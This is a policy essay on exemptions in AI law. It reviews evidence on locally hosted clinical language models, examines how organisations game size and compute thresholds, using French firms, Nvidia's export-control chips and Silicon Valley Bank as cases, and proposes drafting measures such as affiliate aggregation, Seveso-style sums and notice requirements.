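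Hospitals said they had tested 21 of the 58 installations before use, and published results for 13. No hospital explained its test data or methods. The hospitals reported 90 to 100 percent accuracy in diagnosis, whereas independent studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62 to 89 percent. The two sets of tests used different cases, so the gap doesn't prove that hospitals exaggerated. Some hospitals may also have done tests they didn't publish. But Jiang and colleagues found only two relevant studies published before April 2025, so the first hospitals to install DeepSeek had almost no outside evidence.

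A hospital can install a model that many of its doctors don't use. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 Chinese medical professionals, of whom 43 percent said that their institution had installed DeepSeek. Yet 80 percent of all respondents had never used it to write clinical notes. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks and online platforms, so these percentages may not hold for Chinese hospitals in general. But they suggest that counting installations overstates how many patients the models affect.

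Chinese regulation puts most duties on the companies that supply AI models and few on the hospitals that install them, according to Jiang and colleagues. So far, the hospitals have adopted AI quickly, done some testing and published very little evidence. A broad clinical exemption might produce similar results elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this has harmed patients, but such harm would be hard to detect because the hospitals publish so little.

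### Trials of language models on hospital machines

The most encouraging trial comes from Shanghai. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, ran Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on a hospital's internal server. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other had the model's advice. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The junior pharmacists missed 28 of these when working alone and one when they had the model's advice. Average review time fell by about half with the advice.

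Much of the safety came from the software the hospital built around the model. When the model relied on its training alone, it made false statements about 19.7 percent of the prescriptions. When the software also gave it the official package insert for each drug, the rate fell to 4.7 percent. But the prescriptions in the trial contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the results don't show whether the model would catch one. The pharmacists were also reviewing old cases, so their decisions affected no patients.

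Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, putting 50 questions from everyday cancer care to three senior radiation oncologists and to a medical model with 70 billion parameters running on a desktop Mac. Doctors who didn't know the source of each answer judged 16 percent of the model's answers potentially harmful, compared with 13 percent of the experts'. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 50 answers are too few to show that the model is as safe as an expert. Its true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be from 8 to 29 percent.

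Other studies measure how much doctors use these systems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a model that a hospital ran on its own premises, first with 28 physicians and then with 1,028 users. Wide use is weak evidence of safety, since doctors may like a tool that saves them time even if it is occasionally wrong.

A randomised trial in Kenya followed patients in primary care clinics rather than hospitals. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with a language model's help. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 percent in the group without it, a difference that wasn't significant after adjustment. Reviewers found no sign that the model had harmed anyone. The trial supports cautious use under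 supervision, but it didn't test whether a hospital can safely run a model by itself.

### What local hosting gains and loses

The main attraction of running a model on the hospital's own server is privacy, because patient records don't have to go to an outside company. Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, name privacy and cost among the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals, and argue that models like DeepSeek's help with both. But the hospital must then protect the server, which may be difficult if its IT department is small.

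A local model also stays the same until the hospital changes it. A vendor can update a remote model overnight, and earlier test results may then no longer apply. But a fixed model becomes outdated as treatments change, and its accuracy can fall if the hospital starts to admit different patients.

A hospital that runs its own AI loses the vendor's monitoring. A company that serves 500 hospitals may notice from a few complaints that its model gets a certain dose wrong, and can correct the error for all of them. A single hospital running its own copy may see the error once and take it for bad luck. But vendors' updates help only if hospitals install them. More than 100 health-care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released the second.

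A hospital that hosts its own AI also loses the filters that a vendor uses to screen requests and answers. This matters most for a chatbot that talks to patients, where a filter might stop dangerous advice about an overdose. The hospital would have to add and test its own filter.

### What this means for exemptions

A compute limit is almost no help in identifying dangerous clinical tools. Epic's first sepsis model used logistic regression, a statistical method that needs hardly any computing, and it missed two-thirds of cases. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover many spreadsheets. In Shanghai, a single model made false statements about four times as often without the package inserts as with them, although its training compute was the same. A clinical exemption should depend instead on what the tool does and what happens to a patient when it is wrong.

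Small hospitals have trouble testing AI tools, partly because of money and partly because they treat too few cases. Suppose a hospital treats 80 sepsis cases a year and its tool catches 60 percent of them. From a year of cases, the hospital can measure that rate only to within about 11 percentage points either way. In a three-month trial with 20 cases, the margin is about 21 points. Michigan had 1,345 cases in four months, enough for a margin of about 3 points.

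Twenty small hospitals that pooled their results would have 1,600 cases a year and a margin of error of about 2 points. They could do this without sharing patient records, as in the 2026 study of Epic's model, where each health system ran the analysis on its own data and the researchers then compared the results. Each hospital would still need to look at its own figures, because a pooled average can hide a hospital where the tool works badly. Even 80 cases are enough to show that a tool catches 30 percent of cases instead of 60.

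A shared testing service could therefore take over much of the work, but not all of it:

| Duty | What a shared service can do | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Write the tests and pool the results | Run them on its own records and choose the alert setting |
| Check for bias | Combine results for groups with few patients in each hospital | Record the relevant patient data accurately |
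| Monitor the tool in use | Compare hospitals and warn them of faults | Record missed cases and false alarms |
| Manage versions | Track updates and known problems | Know which version it runs, and update or withdraw it |
| Oversee decisions | Provide training | Give staff the time and authority to overrule the tool |

If, to use invented figures, the service cost $500,000 a year and had 100 members, each would pay $5,000. Sharing would lower the fixed cost in the break-even formula and keep most of the protection. Lawmakers could let small hospitals join instead of doing their own testing, and pay the fee for those that can't afford it. They shouldn't waive the duties in the last column, because only the hospital can perform them. A hospital without the staff for these duties could still use a model to draft letters that a doctor corrects, but it shouldn't rely on one to detect sepsis.

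## How are exemptions gamed?

Gaming an exemption means arranging an organisation, project or model to qualify for it while staying as dangerous as before. For example, if a law excuses small hospitals from testing their AI tools, other organisations have a reason to present themselves as small hospitals.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls gaming of this kind "avoision", a lawyers' word for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The paper defines it as conduct that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. Making a false statement to a regulator is evasion, but a company that wants to escape a limit may choose either avoision or evasion, depending on which is cheaper.

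### When gaming pays

A company gains from gaming if the compliance cost it avoids, C, exceeds the cost of the arrangement, D, plus the expected fine:

C > D + p × f

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing an AI system into line with the EU AI Act can cost up to €400,000. A company that avoided the full €400,000 by spending €100,000 on lawyers and a reorganisation would save €300,000. If it is a large company that could be fined €15 million, a 2 percent chance that a regulator or court rejects the arrangement and imposes the full fine would cancel the gain.

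A small company with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000, so even if it were certain to be fined, the fine would only cancel what it gained by gaming the exemption. The lower cap protects small companies that make honest mistakes, but it also lowers the penalty for deliberate gaming. Comparing the fine with the gain leaves out some deterrents. A regulator can also order a company to withdraw its system, and a company that loses its case still has to comply.

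### Six ways to game an exemption

| Method | Possible case under an AI law | Whose exemption it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just under a limit | A laboratory delays a contract until January to keep the year's revenue at $499 million | Small companies |
| Dividing a business or project | A group puts its model into a separate company with little revenue | Small companies |
| Relabelling commercial work as research | A company pays a university to develop its product | Universities |
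| Declaring a narrower purpose | A vendor sells a diagnostic tool as an aid to record-keeping | Hospitals |
| Moving to another jurisdiction | A company runs its model abroad and sends only the results | None; the company escapes the whole law |
| Lobbying to raise the limit | A trade association asks for a higher revenue threshold | Any of the three |

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warn in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that developers can also use technical means to make a model more capable than its counted compute suggests.

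The American state laws add together the revenue of affiliates, so a company can't qualify for an exemption simply by splitting into affiliates. But they don't add the revenue of companies linked only by contract. A laboratory could license its model cheaply to an unrelated firm that earns $2 billion from it, and only the licence fee would count as the laboratory's revenue. The EU's rule on in-house devices instead encourages organisations to merge. A single legal entity can use its own tool at all its sites, so two hospitals that want to share one have a reason to merge on paper.

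Colonna feared that developers would **relabel work as research** to qualify for an exemption. Yew and colleagues add that this can happen without a plan. The same team may do research and build products, and a company can leave its data in the research department knowing that some will probably "leak" into commercial projects. They also cite two precedents. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, whereas several American defendants lost in court after claiming that they had used a patented invention only for experiments. A research label therefore offers less protection when a court can examine the commercial motive.

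**Declaring a narrower purpose** has a precedent in the car industry. Chrysler designed the 2001 PT Cruiser to count as a light truck, a class with looser environmental standards than passenger cars. In medicine, a vendor might claim that its software only advises and that a doctor makes every decision. Yew and colleagues call this a human "veneer" and point out that people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice, so a nominal reviewer may not make patients any safer. American device law is harder to game this way because the test is whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, not just whether one is involved.

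A company can also declare too broad a purpose. The EU Act treats many educational uses of AI as high-risk, so it could face fewer duties by presenting a tutoring system as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

**Moving abroad** is easiest for companies. A university could let a foreign partner train the model, but a hospital can't move its patients. The EU Act addresses the simplest version of this tactic by covering foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might then have an employee abroad read the output and send her own decision to Europe. Courts don't always accept such arguments. When Google argued that an Illinois biometric data law didn't apply to its remote servers, a judge let the case proceed because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in the state.

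**Lobbying** is open and lawful, and it changes the rule for everyone. A regulator can't undo it by inspecting one company more closely.

### French firms at 50 employees

The best-known evidence on staying under a limit comes from France, where a company with 50 employees must set up a works council (an elected body representing staff), form a health and safety committee and share its profits with employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, including about 200,000 manufacturers.

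The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France, unusually many firms had just under 50 employees, and the number of firms dropped sharply at 50 and stayed lower than expected above that size. Firms were also more likely to stay the same size just below the 50-employee limit. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, while only 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of those with 52 stayed the same size.

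From the shape of this distribution, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, mostly from unemployment, which rises because French wages can't fall enough to offset the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP, nearly all of it compliance costs, and only 0.02 percent of GDP would be lost because firms were the wrong size. Bunching can therefore be easy to see yet account for little of a rule's cost. The estimates exclude any wider benefits of the rules, such as fewer accidents at work.

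The researchers thought that lying about headcount couldn't be a major factor, because employers risked heavy fines and prison, and the state had 2,190 inspectors in 2009. Firms near the limit also invested more per worker and had their staff work longer hours, as one would expect if they were really avoiding new hires. Splitting into subsidiaries couldn't explain the whole pattern either, because the drop at 50 employees also appeared among independent firms. But the drop was smaller when the researchers combined subsidiaries into groups, which suggests that some owners did divide their businesses.

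Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, concluded that some firms do lie about their headcount. When they recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax return, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, and firms with 51 tended to leave out two, so that both declared 49.

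Under-reporting headcount seems to have helped firms avoid setting up works councils. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent once declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when actual headcount passed 49. Firms that under-reported later grew about as fast as those that didn't.

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains why under-reporting headcount was safe. A wrong headcount on the tax return carried no substantial penalty, whereas errors in payroll declarations could bring heavy fines. Workers and unions also could not calculate the headcount that legally triggered the duties, because they could not obtain the necessary details of employment contracts.

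Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll data and found a break at 50, though a fainter one. They argued that their cost estimate depends mainly on the lower number of firms above the limit, not on the spike. The later work is stronger evidence about the spike because it compares declared and actual headcounts firm by firm. It also casts doubt on the estimate of 3.4 percent of GDP, which assumes that firms above the limit obeyed the law.

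A study of more than 150,000 French firms, summarised by the American think tank ITIF (2021), found that the rules stifled innovation in firms with just under 50 employees. The same doubt applies to this finding, because Askenazy and colleagues list the study among those that generally rely on declared headcounts.

An AI law that relies on developers' own figures could have the same problem. Revenue figures are fairly reliable because auditors already check them. Training compute is harder to verify from outside. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written to support the EU AI Act, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

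### Chips designed for the export limits

The clearest case of designing a product around a limit involves AI chips. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China. The main rule covered a chip only if its processing score exceeded one limit and the speed of its connections to other chips reached another. The processing score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

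Nvidia's A100 was above both limits. Within about a month, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but slower connections. It later did the same with its next generation of chips, offering the H800.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Above the 2022 limits (4,800 **and** 600) | Above the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
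| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The rule covered only chips that exceeded both of its limits, so Nvidia could escape it by reducing whichever quantity mattered less to its customers. It kept the processing power and reduced the other. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness because it covers only companies that exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold.

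The Commerce Department revised the rule on October 17, 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and added one of processing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit with many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 1.3 percent below the new limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it the next day. The government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

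The year between the two rules mattered. DeepSeek reports that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. It built R1 on V3, and R1's release in January 2025 set off the rush to install DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals.

The H800 kept nearly everything that made the original chip useful for training large models. The H20 was much worse for training because it had only about 15 percent of the H800's processing power, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. If the limits were meant to slow the training of large models in China, the first largely failed and the second partly worked, even though the H20 was designed to fit just under it.

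### The bank that stayed below a higher limit

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology start-ups, shows what can happen after a limit rises. Until 2018, American banks came under stricter federal supervision when their assets reached $50 billion. Congress then raised the limit to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide which rules to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

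Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate for a higher limit in 2015, when the bank was approaching the old one. Many other regional banks wanted the same change, so his request may have made no difference. The bank then grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It was still below the $250 billion limit when it collapsed in March 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

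The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision and called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" by the bank. It also blamed its supervisors for not fully appreciating the bank's weaknesses as it grew and for doing too little about those they found.

In the review's account, the higher limit was also a cause. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's finding that the bank had lower requirements for capital and liquidity (cash and assets it could sell quickly). According to the review, stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

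Critics dispute how much the limit mattered. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objects that the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on the 2018 reform instead of on inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from the newsletter bankregblog, describes the review's conclusions about a softer style of supervision as the most interesting and also "the most nebulous".

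The Federal Reserve had a reason to share the blame with Congress. But rising interest rates affected every bank, so they alone can't explain why this one was so fragile. The review attributes its fragility to a concentrated business, poor management of interest-rate risk and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Total assets measure none of these. The case is therefore weak evidence that the old limit would have saved the bank, but better evidence that raising a size limit can exempt an organisation whose danger has little to do with its size.

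### What has been observed in AI?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a developer reduced its training compute, split its company or relabelled its work to escape an AI safety threshold. Yew and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the EU Act, so they relied on precedents from other fields. Kumar and Manning mention that compute thresholds could discourage companies from releasing models above them, but only as a possibility that might make their forecast wrong.

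The lack of cases is weak evidence of what developers will do. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's law and the EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Bunching would also be nearly impossible to detect. The French researchers had records for hundreds of thousands of firms, whereas Epoch AI's list contained 33 models above 10^25 operations. Epoch's estimates of undisclosed compute are too rough to distinguish a model just below the limit from one just above it. Even an accurate figure just below the limit wouldn't reveal the developer's motive, because developers also limit compute to save money.

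A few episodes come close to gaming. Under the early New York rule that let companies judge whether it applied to them, many did nothing. Yew and colleagues also report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Workday has lobbied openly for this definition, which would let a company whose software combines several AI scores for a human recruiter argue that none of them controls the outcome.

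In September 2024, Meta released versions of Llama 3.2 that can interpret images, but their licence gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. Meta had attributed the decision to the unpredictability of European regulation, though its main dispute with regulators at the time was about personal data. The episode shows that a developer will withhold a model from a large market for legal reasons, but it doesn't show that the AI Act's compute limit was one of those reasons.

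Of the six methods, only lobbying over the scope of AI laws is clearly in use. Device makers asked unsuccessfully for medical AI to be removed from the AI Act's high-risk regime, but the EU did extend its relief for small companies to firms with up to 749 staff. Such requests can be reasonable, and lawmakers can judge them by asking for evidence that the newly exempt systems are harmless.

Experts disagree about how much gaming to expect. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, who wrote the part on thresholds in Weil and colleagues' comments, call training compute "a difficult proxy to circumvent", though they accept that models distilled from larger ones are a problem. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that a compute limit encourages companies to fit their models under it without making them less dangerous. They are partly talking about different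 kinds of gaming. A developer can hardly hide a $140 million training run from the company that rents it the chips, but it can lawfully keep a run below the limit.

### Gaming or legitimate adaptation?

Getting just under a legal limit is gaming if the number falls but the danger doesn't. A toy maker that cuts the lead in its plastic parts from 150 to 99 parts per million to meet a limit isn't gaming it, because the toy is now safer. A French employer who declares 49 workers instead of 50 may have the same motive, but the lower number doesn't make anything safer.

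Suppose a start-up plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but cuts this to 9 × 10^25 to avoid California's law. If the smaller model can't help anyone plan a cyberattack, as the larger one could have, the rule has made the public safer without an inspection. But a better training method may give the smaller model the same abilities, in which case the start-up has escaped its duties without reducing the danger. The only way to know which has happened is to test the model.

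Some exemptions reward safer behaviour. A small clinic that gave up fine-tuning to keep its exemption under Colorado's 2024 act was doing what the legislature wanted. The same is true of a hospital that avoids the duties for triage tools by using its model only to draft letters, as long as staff don't also quietly use it to rank patients.

Withdrawing from a market to avoid its rules can be a form of gaming when the product can still harm people there. If a company avoids the EU's duties by withholding from Europe a model that could help make a biological weapon, Europeans are hardly safer, because a thief could still steal the model and a pathogen made with its help could still reach them. Withdrawing a biased hiring tool from Europe can instead count as adaptation, because European job applicants are then safe from it.

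## How can an exemption resist gaming?

To stop companies from getting under the threshold without reducing the danger, drafters can make the measured number harder to manipulate, attach conditions to the exemption, or let a regulator override it. Most of these tools already exist in law, but they are spread across different statutes.

### Counting affiliates together

California, New York and Illinois add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, and they count control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", so a group gains nothing by placing a holding company between the parent and the laboratory. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and New York's law also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert. That might cover companies that cooperate without a common owner, but the state would have to prove the cooperation.

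The rule can be hard on a start-up that shares a controlling investor with a large company. Suppose an investment fund controls both a supermarket chain with $600 million in revenue and a start-up that has trained a frontier model and has $5 million in revenue. The start-up counts as large, even if it can't use the supermarket chain's money. A minority investor without control wouldn't have this effect, so founders can avoid the problem by choosing their investors carefully.

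The state laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, the phrase "together with its affiliates" appears only in the revenue test. If two sister companies each train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, neither is a frontier developer, whatever their parent company's revenue.

### The Seveso sum

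European chemical safety law has a rule for this situation. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated in 1976. It sets a limit in tonnes for each dangerous substance. If a site holds several substances and each is below its limit, the operator divides each quantity q by its limit Q and adds the results. The duties apply if

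q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

For example, the lower limits are 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia gets

6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2

The operator must therefore notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. A second set of limits, 25 and 200 tonnes, triggers stricter duties. The sum is only 0.39 against those limits, so the site stays in the lower tier.

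The two sister companies get the same result against a limit of 10^26 operations:

(6 × 10^25)/10^26 + (6 × 10^25)/10^26 = 1.2

Under a Seveso rule, both would have duties. But this sum probably doesn't measure danger. Chlorine and ammonia can escape in the same accident and poison the same people, so it makes sense to add their quantities. If it takes a model trained with 10^26 operations to help someone build a weapon, a person who consults two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each still won't get enough help. A company with 20 unrelated models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations each would also reach a sum of 1, although each model is at a twentieth of the limit. For separate models, the largest training run is a better guide to catastrophic risk than the total.

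Under Seveso III, operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, so they don't add a substance that is only flammable to one that is only toxic. Each sum covers only one establishment, which the text on LawPlayer defines as the whole location under an operator's control. A company with a sum of 0.6 at each of two distant factories therefore stays below the limit at both.

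The equivalent for AI would be to add only the compute that goes into the same model or product. If one sister company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and the other continues training it with as many again, the result is a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Adding the compute also makes sense if they merge two specialist models into one. If the models stay separate, the total shows only that the group could carry out a training run above the limit. That is a good reason to ask about its training plans, but not to impose the full duties.

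Adding affiliates together works much better for harm to individuals. If ten subsidiaries sell the same faulty diagnostic tool, each to hospitals that treat 50,000 patients, the tool can harm 500,000 patients. A law that exempts vendors with few users should therefore add up users across affiliates.

Seveso III also has an allowance for small amounts, which the European Commission (2018) calls the "2% rule". Operators can ignore a substance if they hold no more than 2 percent of its limit and store it where it can't start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For AI, 2 percent of 10^26 is 2 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $2.8 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. The hospital's fine-tuning in the earlier example used about a five-thousandth of that many operations. The storage condition would also be useful for AI, because a little fine-tuning can remove a powerful model's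 safeguards, much as a small explosive can rupture a large tank of chlorine beside it.

### The ruling on split projects

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a similar problem in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96. Irish law exempted certain projects below a fixed size from environmental assessment. Under a 50-hectare limit, for example, a company that wanted to dig peat from 90 hectares could avoid assessment by applying for two sites of 45 hectares each.

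The court ruled against Ireland. According to the summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, it held that developers must not be able to defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects. If a state ignores cumulative effects, all projects of a certain type might escape assessment even though their combined effects are significant. The environmental news service edie reports a further objection, that size thresholds ignore a project's nature and location, even though a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place.

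The ruling interprets an environmental directive, so it doesn't directly govern AI thresholds, but both objections apply to them too. A single training run split between two companies is like the divided peat site, and a small model trained on dangerous biological data is like a small project in a sensitive place. Adding up the two companies' compute would catch the split run but not the biological model, which a regulator has to assess individually.

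### Following a model through later training

The three state laws count later training together with the original run, so later training can push a model over the limit, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. A developer can't stop the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations and exclude the rest by calling it fine-tuning.

This rule creates uncertainty for small organisations that modify other people's models, as the hospital chain's position showed. A 2 percent allowance would remove most of that uncertainty. Modifiers also have to know how much compute the original model took, but the transparency reports that the state laws require don't have to include this figure. Requiring it would take the original developer almost no effort and save modifiers from guessing.

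Distillation avoids this way of counting, because the smaller model is a new one, not a modified version of the larger. New York's original act covered this case with a $5 million test for distilled models. According to the text from the New York State Senate, developers had to calculate the cost of the final training run from average published cloud computing prices, so access to cheap chips wouldn't have helped them stay under the threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about 1/28 of the main limit.

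But the act imposed duties only on a "large developer", one that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have had no duties until its seventeenth model. The clause would mainly have stopped leading laboratories from releasing smaller versions of their own models without safeguards.

The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause, as Cooley confirms. A new version would need a lower spending threshold, and a threshold of a few million dollars would still exempt most academic work. It would also need a clearer definition of distillation. The original clause applied only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", so someone would have had to test both models. Learning from AI-written text on the internet shouldn't count as distillation, since nearly every new model does this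 to some extent.

### Averaging and phasing in

A revenue test based on one calendar year gives companies a reason to shift income from one year to the next. Suppose a developer earns $42 million a month, or $504 million a year. If it delays receiving a $10 million payment from December to January, its revenue for the year falls to $494 million, and it doesn't count as large under the state laws the following year.

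The US House of Representatives bill *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, instead uses totals for the past 36 months, which developers recalculate on the first day of every month. If the limit were $1.5 billion over 36 months, equivalent to $500 million a year, the same developer would have a total of $1.512 billion. Delaying $10 million would leave it at $1.502 billion, still above the limit. Delaying a large enough payment would keep the developer below the limit only until the payment arrived.

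A long averaging period can be unfair to a company in decline, which may count as large for up to three years after its income collapses. It also delays coverage of fast-growing companies. A law could cover a developer that exceeds either a 12-month or a 36-month limit, but a start-up with one exceptional year would then lose the benefit of averaging.

Phasing in duties gives new and growing companies time to prepare and weakens the incentive to stay just under a limit. Illinois delays its framework and audit duties until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that first becomes large after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The statute gives no similar grace period for the framework, even though the framework must be written before it can be audited. The FRONTIER Act allows 90 days for both the framework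 and the audit.

The federal bill, read literally, gives each new developer its own 90-day grace period. A group of affiliates could train every new model in a new subsidiary and get another 90 days each time. Congress could prevent this by allowing each group only one grace period.

### Notice and a core of duties

New York's universities don't have to tell anyone that they are using their exemption. Requiring them to notify the regulator would show it where the exempt models are. Universities would also have to state that they are exempt, rather than decide it privately, and that statement could be false. A false notice would need to carry a substantial penalty, which the French firms that under-reported their headcount did not face.

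The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a developer report incidents under an approved federal rule instead of the state's own, provided it declares this first. If the developer then breaks the federal rule, it also violates state law. A university's exemption notice could work the same way, so that breaking the conditions of the exemption would itself be an offence.

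A notice requirement needn't be a large burden if it applies only to developers above the compute limit. Few developers exceed that limit, and most of those that do won't be exempt. A university that honestly forgets to give notice should be able to file it late for a small fee.

The duties that the state laws keep for every frontier developer, such as reporting incidents and making truthful statements, take little work for honest companies. An incident report in Illinois must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

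Enforcement is the weak point because Illinois, like the other two states, reserves these penalties for large developers. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines would apply to everyone, but they could bankrupt a start-up that files a report late. Capping the fines based on a developer's spending would keep them large enough to deter the developer without ruining it.

Employees can also expose gaming, because the engineers who run a training job know how much compute it uses. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers of any size from retaliating against staff who are responsible for managing critical safety risks and report a violation. New York's amendment removed its equivalent protection, according to Cooley. Protecting these employees puts very little burden on a company that follows the law.

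### Ending the exemption on release, sale or transfer

The EU's research exclusion ends when a model reaches the market, and the state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model. Illinois makes a wider exception than California or New York, because sharing a model mainly for "researching" it doesn't count as deployment. A university could therefore send a frontier model's weights to 50 other laboratories without publishing a report. Sharing the weights helps science, but it also creates more copies that could be stolen.

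Model transfers are a larger gap. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have the same weakness as New York, because only developers that already count as large must file a new disclosure statement when a model changes hands. The remedy suggested for New York, making duties follow commercial control of the model, would work for both. It would require an honest university to finish its paperwork before publishing or selling a model, which could delay a project by some weeks.

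### What clinical laboratories do with anthrax

American rules on dangerous pathogens contain a well-designed conditional exemption. The government lists "select agents", such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Organisations that keep them, including universities, must register, have the government vet staff who handle them, and follow security and safety plans. Universities are covered because a pathogen is as dangerous on a campus as anywhere else.

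A hospital laboratory can't know in advance which patient's sample contains anthrax, so the rules exempt clinical and diagnostic laboratories from registration for agents they find in samples sent for diagnosis. The laboratory must report what it found and keep it secure. It must also destroy the agent or transfer it to a registered organisation, normally within seven days. A laboratory that wants to keep the agent has to register.

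This exemption resists gaming because it covers only a brief, necessary activity. An honest laboratory only has to file a report and take care for a few days. A similar rule for AI would suit small developers who discover a dangerous ability only after training. They could report it and then delete the model, hand it to a developer with full safeguards, or accept the full duties.

The comparison between anthrax samples and AI models is weaker in two respects. Laboratories have standard tests for anthrax, whereas experts still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A laboratory also loses nothing by destroying a sample, but a start-up may have spent $14 million on its model and have good reason not to test it too thoroughly.

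### Designating single cases

The select agent list works because the government can name the hazard. For AI, the closest equivalent is the EU's power to designate a single model below the compute limit as posing systemic risk. A company can't escape this power through reorganisation or accounting tricks, because designation doesn't depend on a number the company controls. However, an honest start-up can't be sure whether its model will be designated. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the regulator to give reasons, decide within a fixed time and allow an appeal.

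### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's illustration and isn't taken from any law or bill. It covers only catastrophic risk. "Full duties" means a safety framework, a risk assessment and an outside audit. The amounts are placeholders.

1. **Coverage.** Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has the full duties, unless they are exempt.
2. **Exemptions.** Universities are exempt while they do research. Other developers are exempt if they and their affiliates spent less than $300 million on AI in the past 12 months and less than $900 million in the past 36. Donated computing counts at its market price.
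3. **Counting.** A model's total includes all earlier training, whoever did it, and the training of any model merged into it. A model distilled from a frontier model is also a frontier model. But anyone who uses less than 2 percent of the limit to modify or distil a model isn't its developer, unless they knowingly remove safeguards against catastrophic misuse.
4. **Notice.** Developers above the limit claim an exemption by filing a one-page notice before training.
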